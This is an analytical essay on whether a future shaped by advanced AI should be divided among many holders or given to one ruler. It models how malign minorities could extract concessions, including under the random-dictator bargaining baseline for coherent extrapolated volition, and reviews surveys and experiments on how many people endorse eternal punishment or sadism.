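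Screening candidates for malevolence might reduce p to 0.5 percent. Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop tests that candidates cannot cheat, perhaps by measuring whether their brains respond with pleasure to seeing others in pain. They compare such screening to the background checks for top-secret clearance. If 2 percent of candidates are malign, a test would have to catch about three quarters of them to reduce p to 0.5 percent, assuming it rejects no benign ones. If 10 percent are malign, it would have to catch about 95 percent. No such test exists, and governments could misuse one by declaring their opponents to be psychopaths.

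### When a small share is enough

Now suppose that p and m are both 2 percent and r is 20, but value is no longer proportional to resources, and good holders need only 1 percent of the universe to achieve everything worth achieving. Division then produces all the possible good and 0.4 of harm, for a net value of 0.6. The singleton is still worth 0.58. Division is better by only 0.02, which is the good that the malign share would have displaced if value were proportional to resources.

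Division beats the lottery by much more if the good holders disagree with each other. Suppose there are ten equally large groups of them, each of which can get everything it wants with 1 percent of the resources and considers what the other nine do neither good nor bad. By each group's standards, division is again worth 0.6. In a lottery for sole power, each group has only a 9.8 percent chance of seeing its own ideal realised, and the 2 percent chance of a malign ruler still lowers the expected value by 0.4, so the lottery is worth −0.3. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this case for sharing, and a malign minority of 2 percent does not overturn it as long as harm remains proportional to resources.

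If harm levels off too, the result is reversed. Suppose a malign holder needs only 1 percent of the universe to do the worst possible harm, worth −20. A malign minority with 2 percent then does that harm for certain, so the division is worth −19 if good also levels off, and slightly less if it does not. The expected harm from a singleton with a 2 percent chance of being malign is still only 0.4.

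MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get, and without one the example fails in this form. But harm can also level off because the malign holder wants only a limited amount of it. Suppose ten billion people each receive an equal share of the universe, about a trillion star systems each. Two percent of them are sadists, and each sadist wants only one planet full of victims. Dividing the universe this way produces 200 million such planets. A single ruler drawn by lot from the same people has a 2 percent chance of being a sadist, who would create one such planet. The expected number of victims is therefore ten billion times higher under division.

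How much this matters depends on how much weight one gives to suffering. For someone who thinks good and bad are proportional to resources, one planet and 200 million planets are both negligible among 10^22 star systems. For someone who gives lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering, the difference between one planet and 200 million decides the question.

Fanatics are less likely to stop at one planet, because ideological wants may not level off as selfish ones do. Someone who wants to punish every sinner might go on building prisons. Harm would then grow with resources, and the two cases would tie again.

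*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that some selfish desires can be satisfied in one person but not in a group. Someone who wants to be richer than everyone else is satisfied once they are the richest, but if many people want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. A single ruler would have no rivals to outdo. If the future were divided, holders who are indifferent to suffering might keep expanding their workforces of digital minds to outdo each other, long after they had everything they could use.

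### How to compare a certain small atrocity with an unlikely vast one

If the tie holds, both options have the same expected suffering, and someone who wants only to minimise it has no reason to prefer either. Someone who wants to minimise the chance of any atrocity should choose the singleton, which gives a 98 percent chance of none. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome should choose the division, because it guarantees that the torturers never get more than 2 percent.

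There are many possibilities between one ruler and a division with a known malign share. Suppose some number of holders get equal shares, each has a 2 percent chance of being malign independently of the others, and r is 20. The expected value is 0.58 in every row of the table, but the risks differ greatly.

| Number of equal holders | Chance that at least one is malign | Chance that the future is worse than nothing | Chance that malign holders control everything |
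|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 18% | 18% | practically zero |
| 50 | 64% | 8% | practically zero |
| 200 | 98% | 0.7% | practically zero |

With ten holders, a single malign one has a tenth of the universe, which is more than the break-even share of about 5 percent. With two hundred, ten would have to be malign to reach that share. So one holder or a great many would be much better than ten for minimising the chance that the future is worse than nothing.

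The table assumes that the holders turn malign independently. If an ideology can spread among them, or if they all rely on AI systems with the same flaw, many could turn malign together, and a large number of holders would offer much less protection.

Each of these attitudes has uncomfortable implications when taken to extremes. If the only goal is to minimise the chance of any atrocity, one torture chamber is no better than a galaxy of them. Avoiding the worst case above all else would mean accepting a division in which torturers hold 40 percent of the future to rule out a one-in-a-billion chance of a single malign ruler.

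Ordinary caution doesn't settle the matter either. People who prefer a guaranteed splendid society to a tiny chance of a near-perfect universe don't want to risk a future that is already splendid. A future shared with torturers is not splendid, and people who refuse the first gamble may disagree about whether a small but guaranteed atrocity is the safe choice.

### Who could stop a malign holder

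The formula gives a benign singleton a value of 1, which assumes that it prevents torture everywhere, as total control would allow. A malign singleton would have no authority above it to prevent torture. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI and mind uploading, which might make them immortal, and note that nobody would be left to restrain a dictator's sadism.

Some hope that the ruler would restrain himself, since he would have no rivals to fear, could ask his AI advisers for the truth about anything, and might have centuries to think. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives two reasons for doubt. The ruler might learn what is good and not care. Or he might suspect that learning it would change his wishes, and decide never to learn it so that he could keep them.

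In a division, neighbours may be able to prevent some of the harm a malign minority would do. If they prevent half of the harm from a 2 percent minority, the division at r = 20 is worth 0.78 instead of 0.58. They would have to prevent about 79 percent of it to match a carefully chosen ruler with a 0.5 percent chance of being malign. That is a lot to expect if star systems are as hard to capture as the theory of defence dominance suggests. Some neighbours may even want the malign holder as an ally against a third party.

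The neighbours can also correct mistakes by holders who mean well. A kind ruler might not realise that the digital minds working for him are suffering, and in a singleton nobody has the power to make him listen. If power is divided, some holders might recognise the suffering and try to persuade the others, or pay them to change. But more independent holders also create more opportunities for conflict. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler (2025) treats the number of powerful agents as a risk factor separate from the share of power held by sadists, and warns that reducing one may increase the other.

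Central control has drawbacks even when the ruler is benign. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that removes a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the future 5 percent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The loss outweighs the gain, but the example has no malign minority. If the alternative is instead a division with a malign share of 2 percent at r = 20, that division is worth about 0.57 after accounting for the extinction risk. The world government is worth 0.53 if it has a 2 percent chance of being malign, and 0.74 if it has a 1 percent chance. So the chance that the government is malign matters far more than the loss of diversity.

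### Choosing a ruler, or getting one

The strongest argument for a singleton is that it does better whenever p is lower than m, and m may not be low. If 12 percent of people are fanatics, the upper end of the estimate given earlier, and half of them are malign, an equal division per person would have a malign share of 6 percent, which is worth −0.26 at r = 20. A ruler with a 3 percent chance of being malign would have an expected value of 0.37. It may also be easier to examine one candidate thoroughly than billions of shareholders. And anyone who gives priority to extreme suffering has to weigh a future that will probably have no torturers against one that is certain to have them.

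The best argument for division is that nobody may get to choose the ruler. In the AI-enabled coups that people worry about, one person seizes power before anyone else can. Anyone able to install a carefully chosen ruler would also already have most of the power a ruler needs. Division also leaves most resources with people who are not malign, even if the estimate of m is several times too low.

Suppose humanity tries to appoint a single ruler with a 0.5 percent chance of being malign, but someone may capture the process, and that person would have a 10 percent chance of being malign. If dividing the future among value systems would give malign ones a 2 percent share, trying to appoint a ruler is better in expectation only if the chance of capture is below about 16 percent. If the malign share would be 6 percent, that threshold rises to about 58 percent.

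## Theory: whether a malign minority can bargain for more than its share

The comparison between one ruler and many holders assumed that holders leave each other alone. In practice, holders appalled by a neighbour's plans will want to make a deal with it, and they have reason to offer more the worse its plans are. A malign minority could then end up with much more than its original share. The problem emerged in a debate about what goal to give a superintelligent AI.

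### A parliament that bargains as if a lottery would decide

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want on reflection. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment, the AI would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider every argument, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would then act where most of these idealised people agree. For example, it would prevent an AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly all of them would object, but it would leave pizza toppings alone, because they would still disagree about those.

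People may also disagree, even on reflection, about things that matter far more than pizza. For such cases the entry borrows a model from moral philosophy. In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with the philosopher Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) asks what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is right. He imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote.

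Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc with 51 percent of the delegates would never need to bargain, so Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The belief gives even the largest bloc a reason to make concessions to a small one. In his example, someone who gives 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risk.

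Newberry and Ord worked this out more fully in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Their example is a diner whose moral parliament has a hundred delegates. Forty care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie, but the other sixty strongly object to pork, and ten of those object just as strongly to clams. Nobody strongly objects to lentil curry, so the parliament probably chooses it, although few delegates like it best.

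The lottery resembles Random Dictator, a procedure in which one randomly drawn voter decides. Newberry and Ord point out that their delegates bargain first, so the winning vote may be for a compromise. But if bargaining fails, each delegate votes for its own favourite and expects one randomly drawn vote to settle everything. This is the disagreement point, or what each party gets without a deal, and critics call it the random-dictator baseline.

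Arbital's version gives every person a delegate. The entry argues that this would protect animals even if few people cared about them, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide whatever they wanted. A small group who cared intensely should therefore get its way. The entry also describes a case where this protection fails. If 90 percent of people would greatly enjoy owning artificial slaves, their enthusiasm could outweigh a minority's objections.

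Newberry and Ord think their parliament resists fanaticism, where one improbable theory dominates a decision because it claims enormous stakes. A theory's number of delegates depends only on its probability, so claiming higher stakes gains it no votes. But a small bloc's bargaining power also depends on how much the other delegates dread what it would do if it won. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, regard the parliament as so loosely specified that its behaviour is hard to predict, and they use formal bargaining theory to study it. In bargaining theory, the outcome if no deal is reached, called the disagreement point, matters a great deal, and a lottery that torturers might win is a very bad disagreement point for everybody else.

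### Cederborg's heretics

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, uses a thought experiment to show that a malign minority can bargain for more than its share. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly and that the parliament votes only once, on which AI to build next, because separate votes on separate questions could leave it preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

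Suppose a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer, and are not trying to gain anything by it. They would most like a superintelligent AI to hurt heretics as much as it can, but they would accept a nearly certain lesser punishment over a small chance of the maximum.

The heretics' delegates also believe in the lottery. They expect the fanatics to vote for maximum punishment unless offered something better, and they think that vote would give it a small chance of happening. If they think a small chance of the maximum is worse than the certainty of the lesser punishment, their best move is to vote for the lesser punishment. Nearly everyone then votes for it, and the AI carries it out.

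The lesser punishment can still be extremely bad. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed to make that heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years. The argument requires only that the AI can think of something far worse.

Suppose a heretic's ideal future is worth 1, the lesser punishment is worth −10, and fanatics are 1 percent of the population. If maximum punishment is worth −2,000, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 20, or about −19, so the heretics vote for the lesser punishment. If maximum punishment is worth only −500, the lottery is worth about −4, and they choose the lottery. With these figures, maximum punishment has to be about 110 times as bad as the lesser punishment before the heretics vote for the lesser one.

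The argument shows that the lesser punishment is better for both sides than no deal, but not that both sides would settle on it. The fanatics would accept any deal they like as much as a 1 percent chance of maximum punishment, so the heretics might hold out for a much milder penalty. Cederborg's outcome is near the worst deal the heretics would accept. Even the mildest deal would punish people for the benefit of a tiny minority.

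This is especially perverse because the heretics are giving in to avoid an outcome that could never happen. The fanatics have 1 percent of the votes and the option with the most votes wins, so they would lose any real vote, but the rules require the other delegates to bargain as if the fanatics might win. Cederborg notes that without this requirement, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

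Fanatics could also divide their victims by offering to spare any heretic who converts and votes to punish the rest. A heretic who expects others to accept has a reason to accept first.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital entry agreeing with Cederborg. His example has malign people, whom he calls trolls, as 1 percent of the population. They really want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. In the terms used here, the harm ratio r is 100. If bargaining fails, the other 99 percent expect

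0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

An empty future is worth 0 to them, so they would rather give the trolls everything, in return for a promise not to build the hell, than take part in the lottery. Yudkowsky concludes that the trolls could "steal the entire future". He thinks this alone is reason enough to reject the random-dictator baseline, and that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

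The trolls can take more than their share only if they also have some harmless use for resources, or if, like Cederborg's fanatics, they would settle for much less than the maximum. If they wanted only hell, and valued it in proportion to its size, they would have no use for resources they had to use harmlessly. A certain hell in 1 percent of the universe would be worth as much to them as a 1 percent chance of hell everywhere, and it would be just as bad for everyone else. There would be nothing to trade, and the trolls would get only their 1 percent.

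### The same problem in an outright division

The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary division of resources, not only to AI systems that bargain under a strange voting rule, although neither Cederborg nor Yudkowsky makes the calculation. Suppose malign holders own 1 percent of the universe and r is 100. If there is no deal, the good holders keep 99 percent, and hell fills the rest. If the good holders care fully about what happens there, this outcome is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them, as in the lottery, so they would again rather cede everything.

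A malign share m causes a loss of m × (1 + r). In return for a promise to do no harm, good holders would let the malign side have a total share of up to that amount, including what it already owns. If the amount is more than 100 percent, they would give up everything.

| Malign share at the start | Largest share others would concede if r = 3 | If r = 20 | If r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 10% |
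| 0.5% | 2% | 10.5% | 50.5% |
| 1% | 4% | 21% | everything |
| 2% | 8% | 42% | everything |
| 6% | 24% | everything | everything |

These are upper limits, and a skilled negotiator on the other side would concede less. The break-even share is the point at which good holders would give up everything.

In a division, a malign minority can bargain for more than its share only if the good holders care about strangers. In the lottery, a fanatic might end up ruling the heretics themselves, so even a selfish heretic has something to fear. In a division, the heretics live elsewhere, and the victims are minds that the malign holder creates in its own territory. A neighbour who cares nothing for these minds values the no-deal outcome at 0.99 and has no reason to give up anything. A neighbour who gives their suffering half its full weight values that outcome at 0.49 and would let the malign side have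 up to 51 percent. The malign side can therefore demand the most from the holders who care most about its victims.

### People who want to do harm and people who only threaten it

Yudkowsky's trolls would build hell even if nobody were watching. A strategic threatener doesn't want the harm itself, and threatens it only because someone will make concessions to prevent it. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he thinks are worthless. Whether or not Bob agrees, he is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

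We can tell the two apart by asking what the holder would do if nobody could make concessions. Refusing to make concessions doesn't discourage a sadist, because he wanted to cause the suffering anyway, but it might discourage Alice. If she knows in advance that Bob never gives in, carrying out her threat uses up resources and gains her nothing.

But this difference may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, warn that groups might modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things that others regard as bad unless those others pay them. Alice becomes just as dangerous as a sadist if she changes herself to want animals to suffer, or if she tells an AI system to hurt them unless Bob pays and then gives up her power to stop it. Bob may also bind himself never to pay. If each of them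 does this before learning what the other has done, the animals suffer, although neither Alice nor Bob originally wanted them to.

People who don't value cruelty could also threaten it. Suppose Alice owns half the universe and threatens to use a fiftieth of her share, 1 percent of the total, for cruelty at r = 100. If she carried out the threat, Bob and anyone else who cares would lose as much as if a sincere sadist owned that 1 percent. So we cannot use surveys of how many people want others to suffer to estimate how common threats would be, because anyone with spare resources could make one.

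Even a few carried-out threats can destroy most of the value of the future, for the same reason that a small malign share can. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. In a comment on the summary, Moorhouse also suggests that if some ways of causing harm are very effective, expected harm could grow with the number of parties, much as expected good does.

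Laws against extortion, which most societies have, might prevent such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would agree to a legal system that did so reliably, or that it would be stable. They also say that little has been written publicly about threats, partly because publicity can make them more likely, and that they have not studied the question closely themselves. Estimates of how common executed threats would be are therefore mostly guesses.

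### Whether fanatics are too rare to matter

Rarity limits what a malign group can extract, but less than one might expect. In the table, a group with a tenth of the share can extract a tenth as much, so a group with one millionth of the universe could get only about 0.01 percent of the universe at r = 100. If r is close to 1, a malign group with 1 percent could at most double its share. The danger is greatest when r is high and malign holders are uncommon but not extremely rare.

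In Cederborg's version, the rarity of fanatics protects heretics even less, because the AI can always invent a worse maximum punishment. If only one person in a million is a fanatic, the maximum has to be roughly a million times as bad as the lesser punishment before the heretics give in. Heretics would refuse the deal if they ignore one-in-a-million chances however bad the outcome, or if harm stops getting worse for them beyond some point. But people routinely pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of disaster, so refusing is much harder to defend if one person in a hundred is a fanatic.

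### Whether the strong would simply refuse

A second reply is that strong parties don't have to bargain with people they could defeat. If the majority could seize the malign holders' 1 percent by using up 5 percent of its own resources, it would have little reason to concede more than about 5 percent, however high r was. Governments with large armies would also have no reason to accept a voting rule that gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, so powerful states are unlikely to adopt the random-dictator baseline in their negotiations.

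How much this helps depends on when the confrontation happens. While everyone still lives on Earth, 99 percent of humanity could probably overpower 1 percent. Once holders have settled separate star systems, defence dominance would raise the limit on what the malign side can demand, and that side could also threaten to torment more victims if attacked. The majority would therefore do better to act early, before it is sure who is malign.

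A majority that can seize the torturers' share can also seize a harmless minority's. Bostrom and Ord wanted a parliament in which small groups have some influence, and relying on force gives that up. Letting the strong decide whom to tolerate also largely abandons the case for dividing the future among many value systems.

### Whether reflection would remove the wish to harm

The parliament represents people as they would be after reflection, and some critics of Cederborg's argument doubt that anyone would still want to punish heretics for ever. A fanatic who learned that his scripture was a forgery might no longer want to punish them. The Arbital entry gives a milder example, in which someone wants revenge on a rival family until a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation changes their mind.

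Reflection might well remove most fanaticism that rests on false beliefs. It is less likely to change sadists or people who refuse to question certain doctrines. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in their Forethought essay that people may accept only the kind of reflection that can never overturn their religion or ideology. An AI could work out what a person would think without such restrictions, but the person might not regard the result as their own view.

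Even if reflection has a high success rate, that may not be enough. Suppose that 2 percent of holders are malign and reflection corrects the values of 99 in 100 of them, so that 0.02 percent remain. At r = 20 the others would let them have at most 0.42 percent of the universe, a minor loss. At r = 1,000 the figure is about 20 percent. In an outright division, moreover, nobody has to reflect, and a holder who can demand a fifth of the universe because of his values has a good reason not to question them.

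### Whether a different baseline would solve it

Yudkowsky himself responds by choosing a different disagreement point. If the malign share lay idle after a failed negotiation, the good holders would still have 0.99, and the malign side could extract nothing beyond its 1 percent. Cederborg proposes instead that the AI ignore a preference about any person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's welfare or that person approves of it.

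Another possible baseline is the world as it would be without the AI, with only those changes allowed that make nobody worse off by their own standards. But suppose one person regards any world in which an AI lets heretics go unpunished as worse than having no AI. He would object to any AI that spares the heretics, and they would object to any AI that punishes them, so his preference is enough to block every possible AI.

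A commenter on the Arbital entry suggests giving each person just enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. This might keep powerful people from fighting over the AI, but it gives the most influence to those who could cause the most trouble. If causing suffering counts as trouble, malign people benefit again.

Designers can pick the baseline only if they control an AI that everyone must obey. When independent powers negotiate with each other, the disagreement point is what would happen without an agreement, and no one can change it by redefining it. To improve it, good holders need the power to prevent the harm, or an agreement on permitted uses before malign holders receive their shares. Once torturers control territory that nobody can capture, the payoff of −0.01 is a real consequence of failing to agree, not just the result of a flawed design.

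### Paying malign holders not to do harm

The same bargaining that lets a malign holder extract resources might also protect the holder's victims. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges after which both parties think the world is better or their moral obligations are better satisfied. In an example from *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post on Ord's idea, a vegetarian agrees to give money to another person's charity for poor people, and in return that person becomes a vegetarian. Neither would choose this for selfish reasons, but each cares more about what the other will do than about what they give up.

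A deal in which a sadist gives up cruelty can work in much the same way. Suppose he has 2 percent of the universe, r is 20, and two units of resources spent on ordinary luxury are worth as much to him as one unit spent on cruelty. He will give up cruelty if he gets at least 4 percent of the universe for ordinary luxury. The others would let him have up to 42 percent. Any figure in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, and if they split the difference equally, he gets 23 percent. The others then have a future worth 0.77 instead of 0.58, even if they place no value on his luxuries.

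At r = 20, a deal is possible with any sadist who would give up one unit of cruelty for fewer than 21 units of luxury, and even a quite committed sadist might accept ten. No deal is possible with someone who wants only suffering, or with a fanatic who sees any bargain over sinners as betrayal.

If the deal gives him resources and he breaks it, he can use 23 percent of the universe for cruelty instead of 2 percent, and the future is worth about −3.8. The deal is therefore better than no deal only if the chance that he breaks it is below about 4 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would solve this problem, but the same technology would let threateners bind themselves to carry out threats. Good holders could reduce the risk by giving him things that are hard to use for cruelty, such as entertainment or services they can withdraw.

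The other parties must also know that the sadist would otherwise cause the harm. If he is bluffing, they have given up 21 percent of the universe for nothing. Giving up that much to avoid 0.4 of harm makes sense only if the chance that he means it is above roughly one half. *Counterfactual Trust* takes its title from this kind of problem, in which one party must trust both that the other will keep the bargain and that they would have acted differently without it. In a vegetarian's case, the worst result is a wasted donation. A sadist who can show that he is sincere gets 23 percent, and so does anyone who can imitate him convincingly.

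An AI that could read minds would catch people who only pretend to be malign, but not people who make themselves malign. Suppose there are a hundred holders with 1 percent each, and none is malign at first. At r = 20, one who turned himself into a sadist of the kind just described could expect about 11.5 percent of the universe in exchange for restraint. If five of them did it, the other ninety-five would face a no-deal outcome of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, and would rather cede everything than accept that. Most people would presumably be horrified at the idea of becoming sadists for profit, but a few exceptions would be enough. A holder who would never change himself might also build an AI system with sadistic goals and negotiate on its behalf.

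Good holders could respond by paying only those who were already malign before the division. That removes the incentive to become malign but requires reliable evidence of what people wanted when the division was made. Good holders also have to agree on who pays. Everyone who cares about the victims benefits from a deal, whoever funds it, so each would prefer that others pay. This reluctance to pay makes large ransoms less likely, but it also reduces the chance that anyone will buy the victims' safety.

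Paying holders who are indifferent to suffering is less risky, since a buyer needs to cover only the extra cost of avoiding it. Britain paid other governments to give up the slave trade on roughly these terms. A buyer can also more easily verify what holders would do without payment if they are already doing it. The owner of an empty star system can claim to be planning whatever its neighbours would pay most to prevent, and they have no existing conduct to check the claim against.

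## Surveys and experiments: how many people want others to suffer, or do not care

The calculations so far used invented figures for the malign share, such as 1, 2 or 6 percent. Researchers have tried to measure how common malign values are, mostly with questionnaires and occasionally by giving people a chance to do harm in a laboratory. People add to the malign share only if they want suffering or do not mind it, would spend resources in ways that cause it, and would still do so after thinking it over. Questionnaires give some evidence about whether people want suffering or do not mind it, but much less about how they would spend resources or whether they would change their minds after thinking it over.

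### Who would build a hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports the most direct evidence, a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever"; that they would create, if they could, "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever"; and that the world should have such a system.

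Because people often answer surveys carelessly, the researchers counted only respondents who agreed with a statement (a rating of 5 or more) and gave consistent answers to two other questions. When asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain, they had to choose "forever", the last of eleven options. When asked what proportion of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever, they had to choose at least 1 percent.

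| Statement | Agree: US, UK | Agree: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agree and pass both checks: US, UK, Pakistan | Agree and pass both checks: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

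The checks make the most difference in Pakistan, where 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, 25 percent agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent gave both of those answers and also said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves it. Many of the people who endorsed an eternal hell evidently did not want it to be eternal, or thought that few people or none deserved it.

Random clicking cannot explain the remaining figures. Someone answering at random would agree with a given statement about three times in seven and choose "forever" one time in eleven, and so would pass all the tests only about 4 percent of the time. People who agree with any statement are a bigger problem, because they can pass every test. The researchers caught some of them by asking what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and excluding anyone whose answers for extremely happy lives and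 unbearable pain added up to more than 110 percent.

They also dropped people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or gave no valid age. That left 1,084 respondents, about 35 percent of the total. A stricter filter, which left 748, gave similar but slightly less retributive results. In Pakistan only 13 percent of respondents passed the main filter. If the researchers recruited about equal numbers in each country, the Pakistani figure of 10.5 percent represents roughly seven people. Even with 180 people, the average per country, a result of 12 percent has a margin of error of about five points.

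That margin assumes random samples, and these samples were not random. The researchers recruited through online platforms, where people may rush through questions to earn more per hour. Among the Americans from one platform, 39 percent called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent from another, and the lower figure is much closer to the one in representative surveys. Professionals translated the questionnaire, but small differences in the meaning of "evil" or "deserving" could still change the answers. The gap between countries is therefore less certain than the finding that some people in every country gave these answers.

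The answers may also overstate how many people want others to suffer. The researchers suspect that many respondents read the statements quickly and used them to express disapproval of evil people. Others may see hell as a deterrent. Someone who wants hell to exist so that nobody will dare commit murder hopes it stays empty, and would get no satisfaction from a future in which many people were imprisoned.

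### What the answers would mean with resources attached

Agreeing with a survey statement doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, so many respondents who say they would create a hell might never use any resources to do so. Suppose that everyone gets an equal share of the future and 12 percent of people say they would create a hell. If only one in a hundred of them would use their share to do it, the malign share is 0.12 percent, and the harm ratio r has to be above 800 to cancel the good that everyone else does. If all of them would, an r of about 7 is enough.

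More than half of respondents thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7 percent or more. One percent of the people alive today is about 80 million. Someone with a share of the future who wanted to punish that many people would need only one planet, a negligible part of that share, so only those who give priority to extreme suffering would give the harm much weight.

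If the holder instead applies the percentage to everyone who will ever live in his territory, he might spend about 1 percent of his share on punishment. At r = 1,000, such malign holders would need only 9 percent of the universe to bring the value of the whole future down to zero. That is less than the proportion who passed the checks on the hell statement in any of the six countries.

People may act on these views more readily in future. Today, anyone who wants to torture his enemies has to build a prison and find people willing to work in it. The fanaticism essay suggests that with a powerful enough AI, causing harm could become as quick and abstract as filling in a questionnaire, because the AI would ask what you want and then do it. The essay compares this to the bombing of Hiroshima, where the crew probably could not have killed the victims by hand.

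Experiments on distance give similar evidence. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, participants were told to kill at least two of ten ladybugs, and as many more as they liked, using a machine that seemed to crush the insects but left them unharmed. Participants felt less bad about the killing when they were more remote from it. But feeling less bad about killing insects is very different from wanting to kill them. An AI that carries out orders could also describe the consequences of an order to the person giving it and ask whether they are sure.

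### Estimating the number of fanatics

People who agreed that we should create hell also tended to show several signs of fanaticism, such as believing that society should always uphold their own core principles whether or not others agree. The correlations were modest, between 0.26 and 0.37, and even the strongest would account for only about a seventh of the variation in people's answers. The people who endorsed hell are therefore not the same group as the fanatics, and the number of fanatics needs a separate estimate.

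The fanaticism essay estimates that there are 500 million to 1 billion fanatics. It mainly uses support for ideological violence as its test, reasoning that a person who endorses violence against a group has usually already decided that he is right and that the group deserves it. The essay covers three kinds of ideology, treating Christian and Muslim fundamentalism separately, and uses the available polls for each.

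| Group | Polls and other evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | In a 2023 poll, about 20 percent of American adults said that God calls Christians to exercise dominion over American society. From a 2008–09 poll in 19 African countries, about 15 percent of Africa's Christians would justify violence against civilians in defence of their religion at least sometimes | 200–250 million |
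| Radical Islamists | In a 2013 poll in 39 countries, support for the death penalty for leaving Islam corresponded to about 350 million people, and support for suicide bombing in defence of Islam at least sometimes to about 150 million | About 400 million |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | Very little usable data | 50–400 million |
| Radical communists and other left-wing extremists | A guess that 5 to 25 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's members, who number over 100 million, are true believers | 5–50 million |

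The rows add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion people, which the essay lowers to allow for people who belong to more than one group. Gallup's polls from 2008 to 2010 give an independent figure of similar size, about 760 million adults who thought it was sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians.

The essay calls its estimate highly uncertain and says that it depends heavily on where one draws the line. Most of the polls are ten to twenty years old. The estimate may be too high if people talk of violence they would never commit, or too low if they hide views they know others condemn. The essay discarded some alarming figures, including a poll in which the equivalent of 40 million Americans agreed that patriots might have to resort to violence to save the country. Many of them may have been thinking of an ordinary war. It also notes that 40 percent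 of Chinese Communist Party members in one survey believed in feng shui, which seems at odds with strict Marxism.

The poll on Christian dominion is weaker evidence than the essay's total suggests, because it did not mention violence. Someone can want the Bible to shape the law and still accept losing an election. The estimate of 400 million Muslims is based on support for executing people who leave the faith. That view is violent and intolerant, but someone who wants an apostate dead does not necessarily want him to suffer, let alone forever. In every group, the great majority of believers do not hold the views being counted.

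The essay's figures don't directly measure how many of these people would use a share of the future to cause intense suffering, which is the number that matters for dividing it. Many fanatics would probably spend their share on monuments, worship and large families, and treat dissenters harshly without building anything like a hell. Conversely, the proportion of people in the survey who would create hell is higher than the essay's estimate for fanatics, which is 6 to 12 percent of the world's population. If both figures are roughly right, many people who endorse hell are not fanatics. It seems more likely that many answers to the hell questions expressed anger that would fade if anyone offered to act on it.

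### Sadists in the laboratory

Psychologists can't let people torture each other, so they study milder acts that sadists might enjoy. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two experiments with Canadian psychology students who took part for course credit. In the first, 71 students chose between four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs got three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a converted coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

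Just under 27 percent chose to kill the bugs, and the same proportion chose to help kill them. Students had earlier rated themselves on items such as "Hurting people is exciting", and those with higher scores were more likely to choose killing. Each standard deviation increase in sadism score was associated with roughly double the odds of that choice. The link held after the researchers controlled for sex, fear of bugs, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A high tolerance for disgusting things did not explain it either, since sadism scores were unrelated to disgust.

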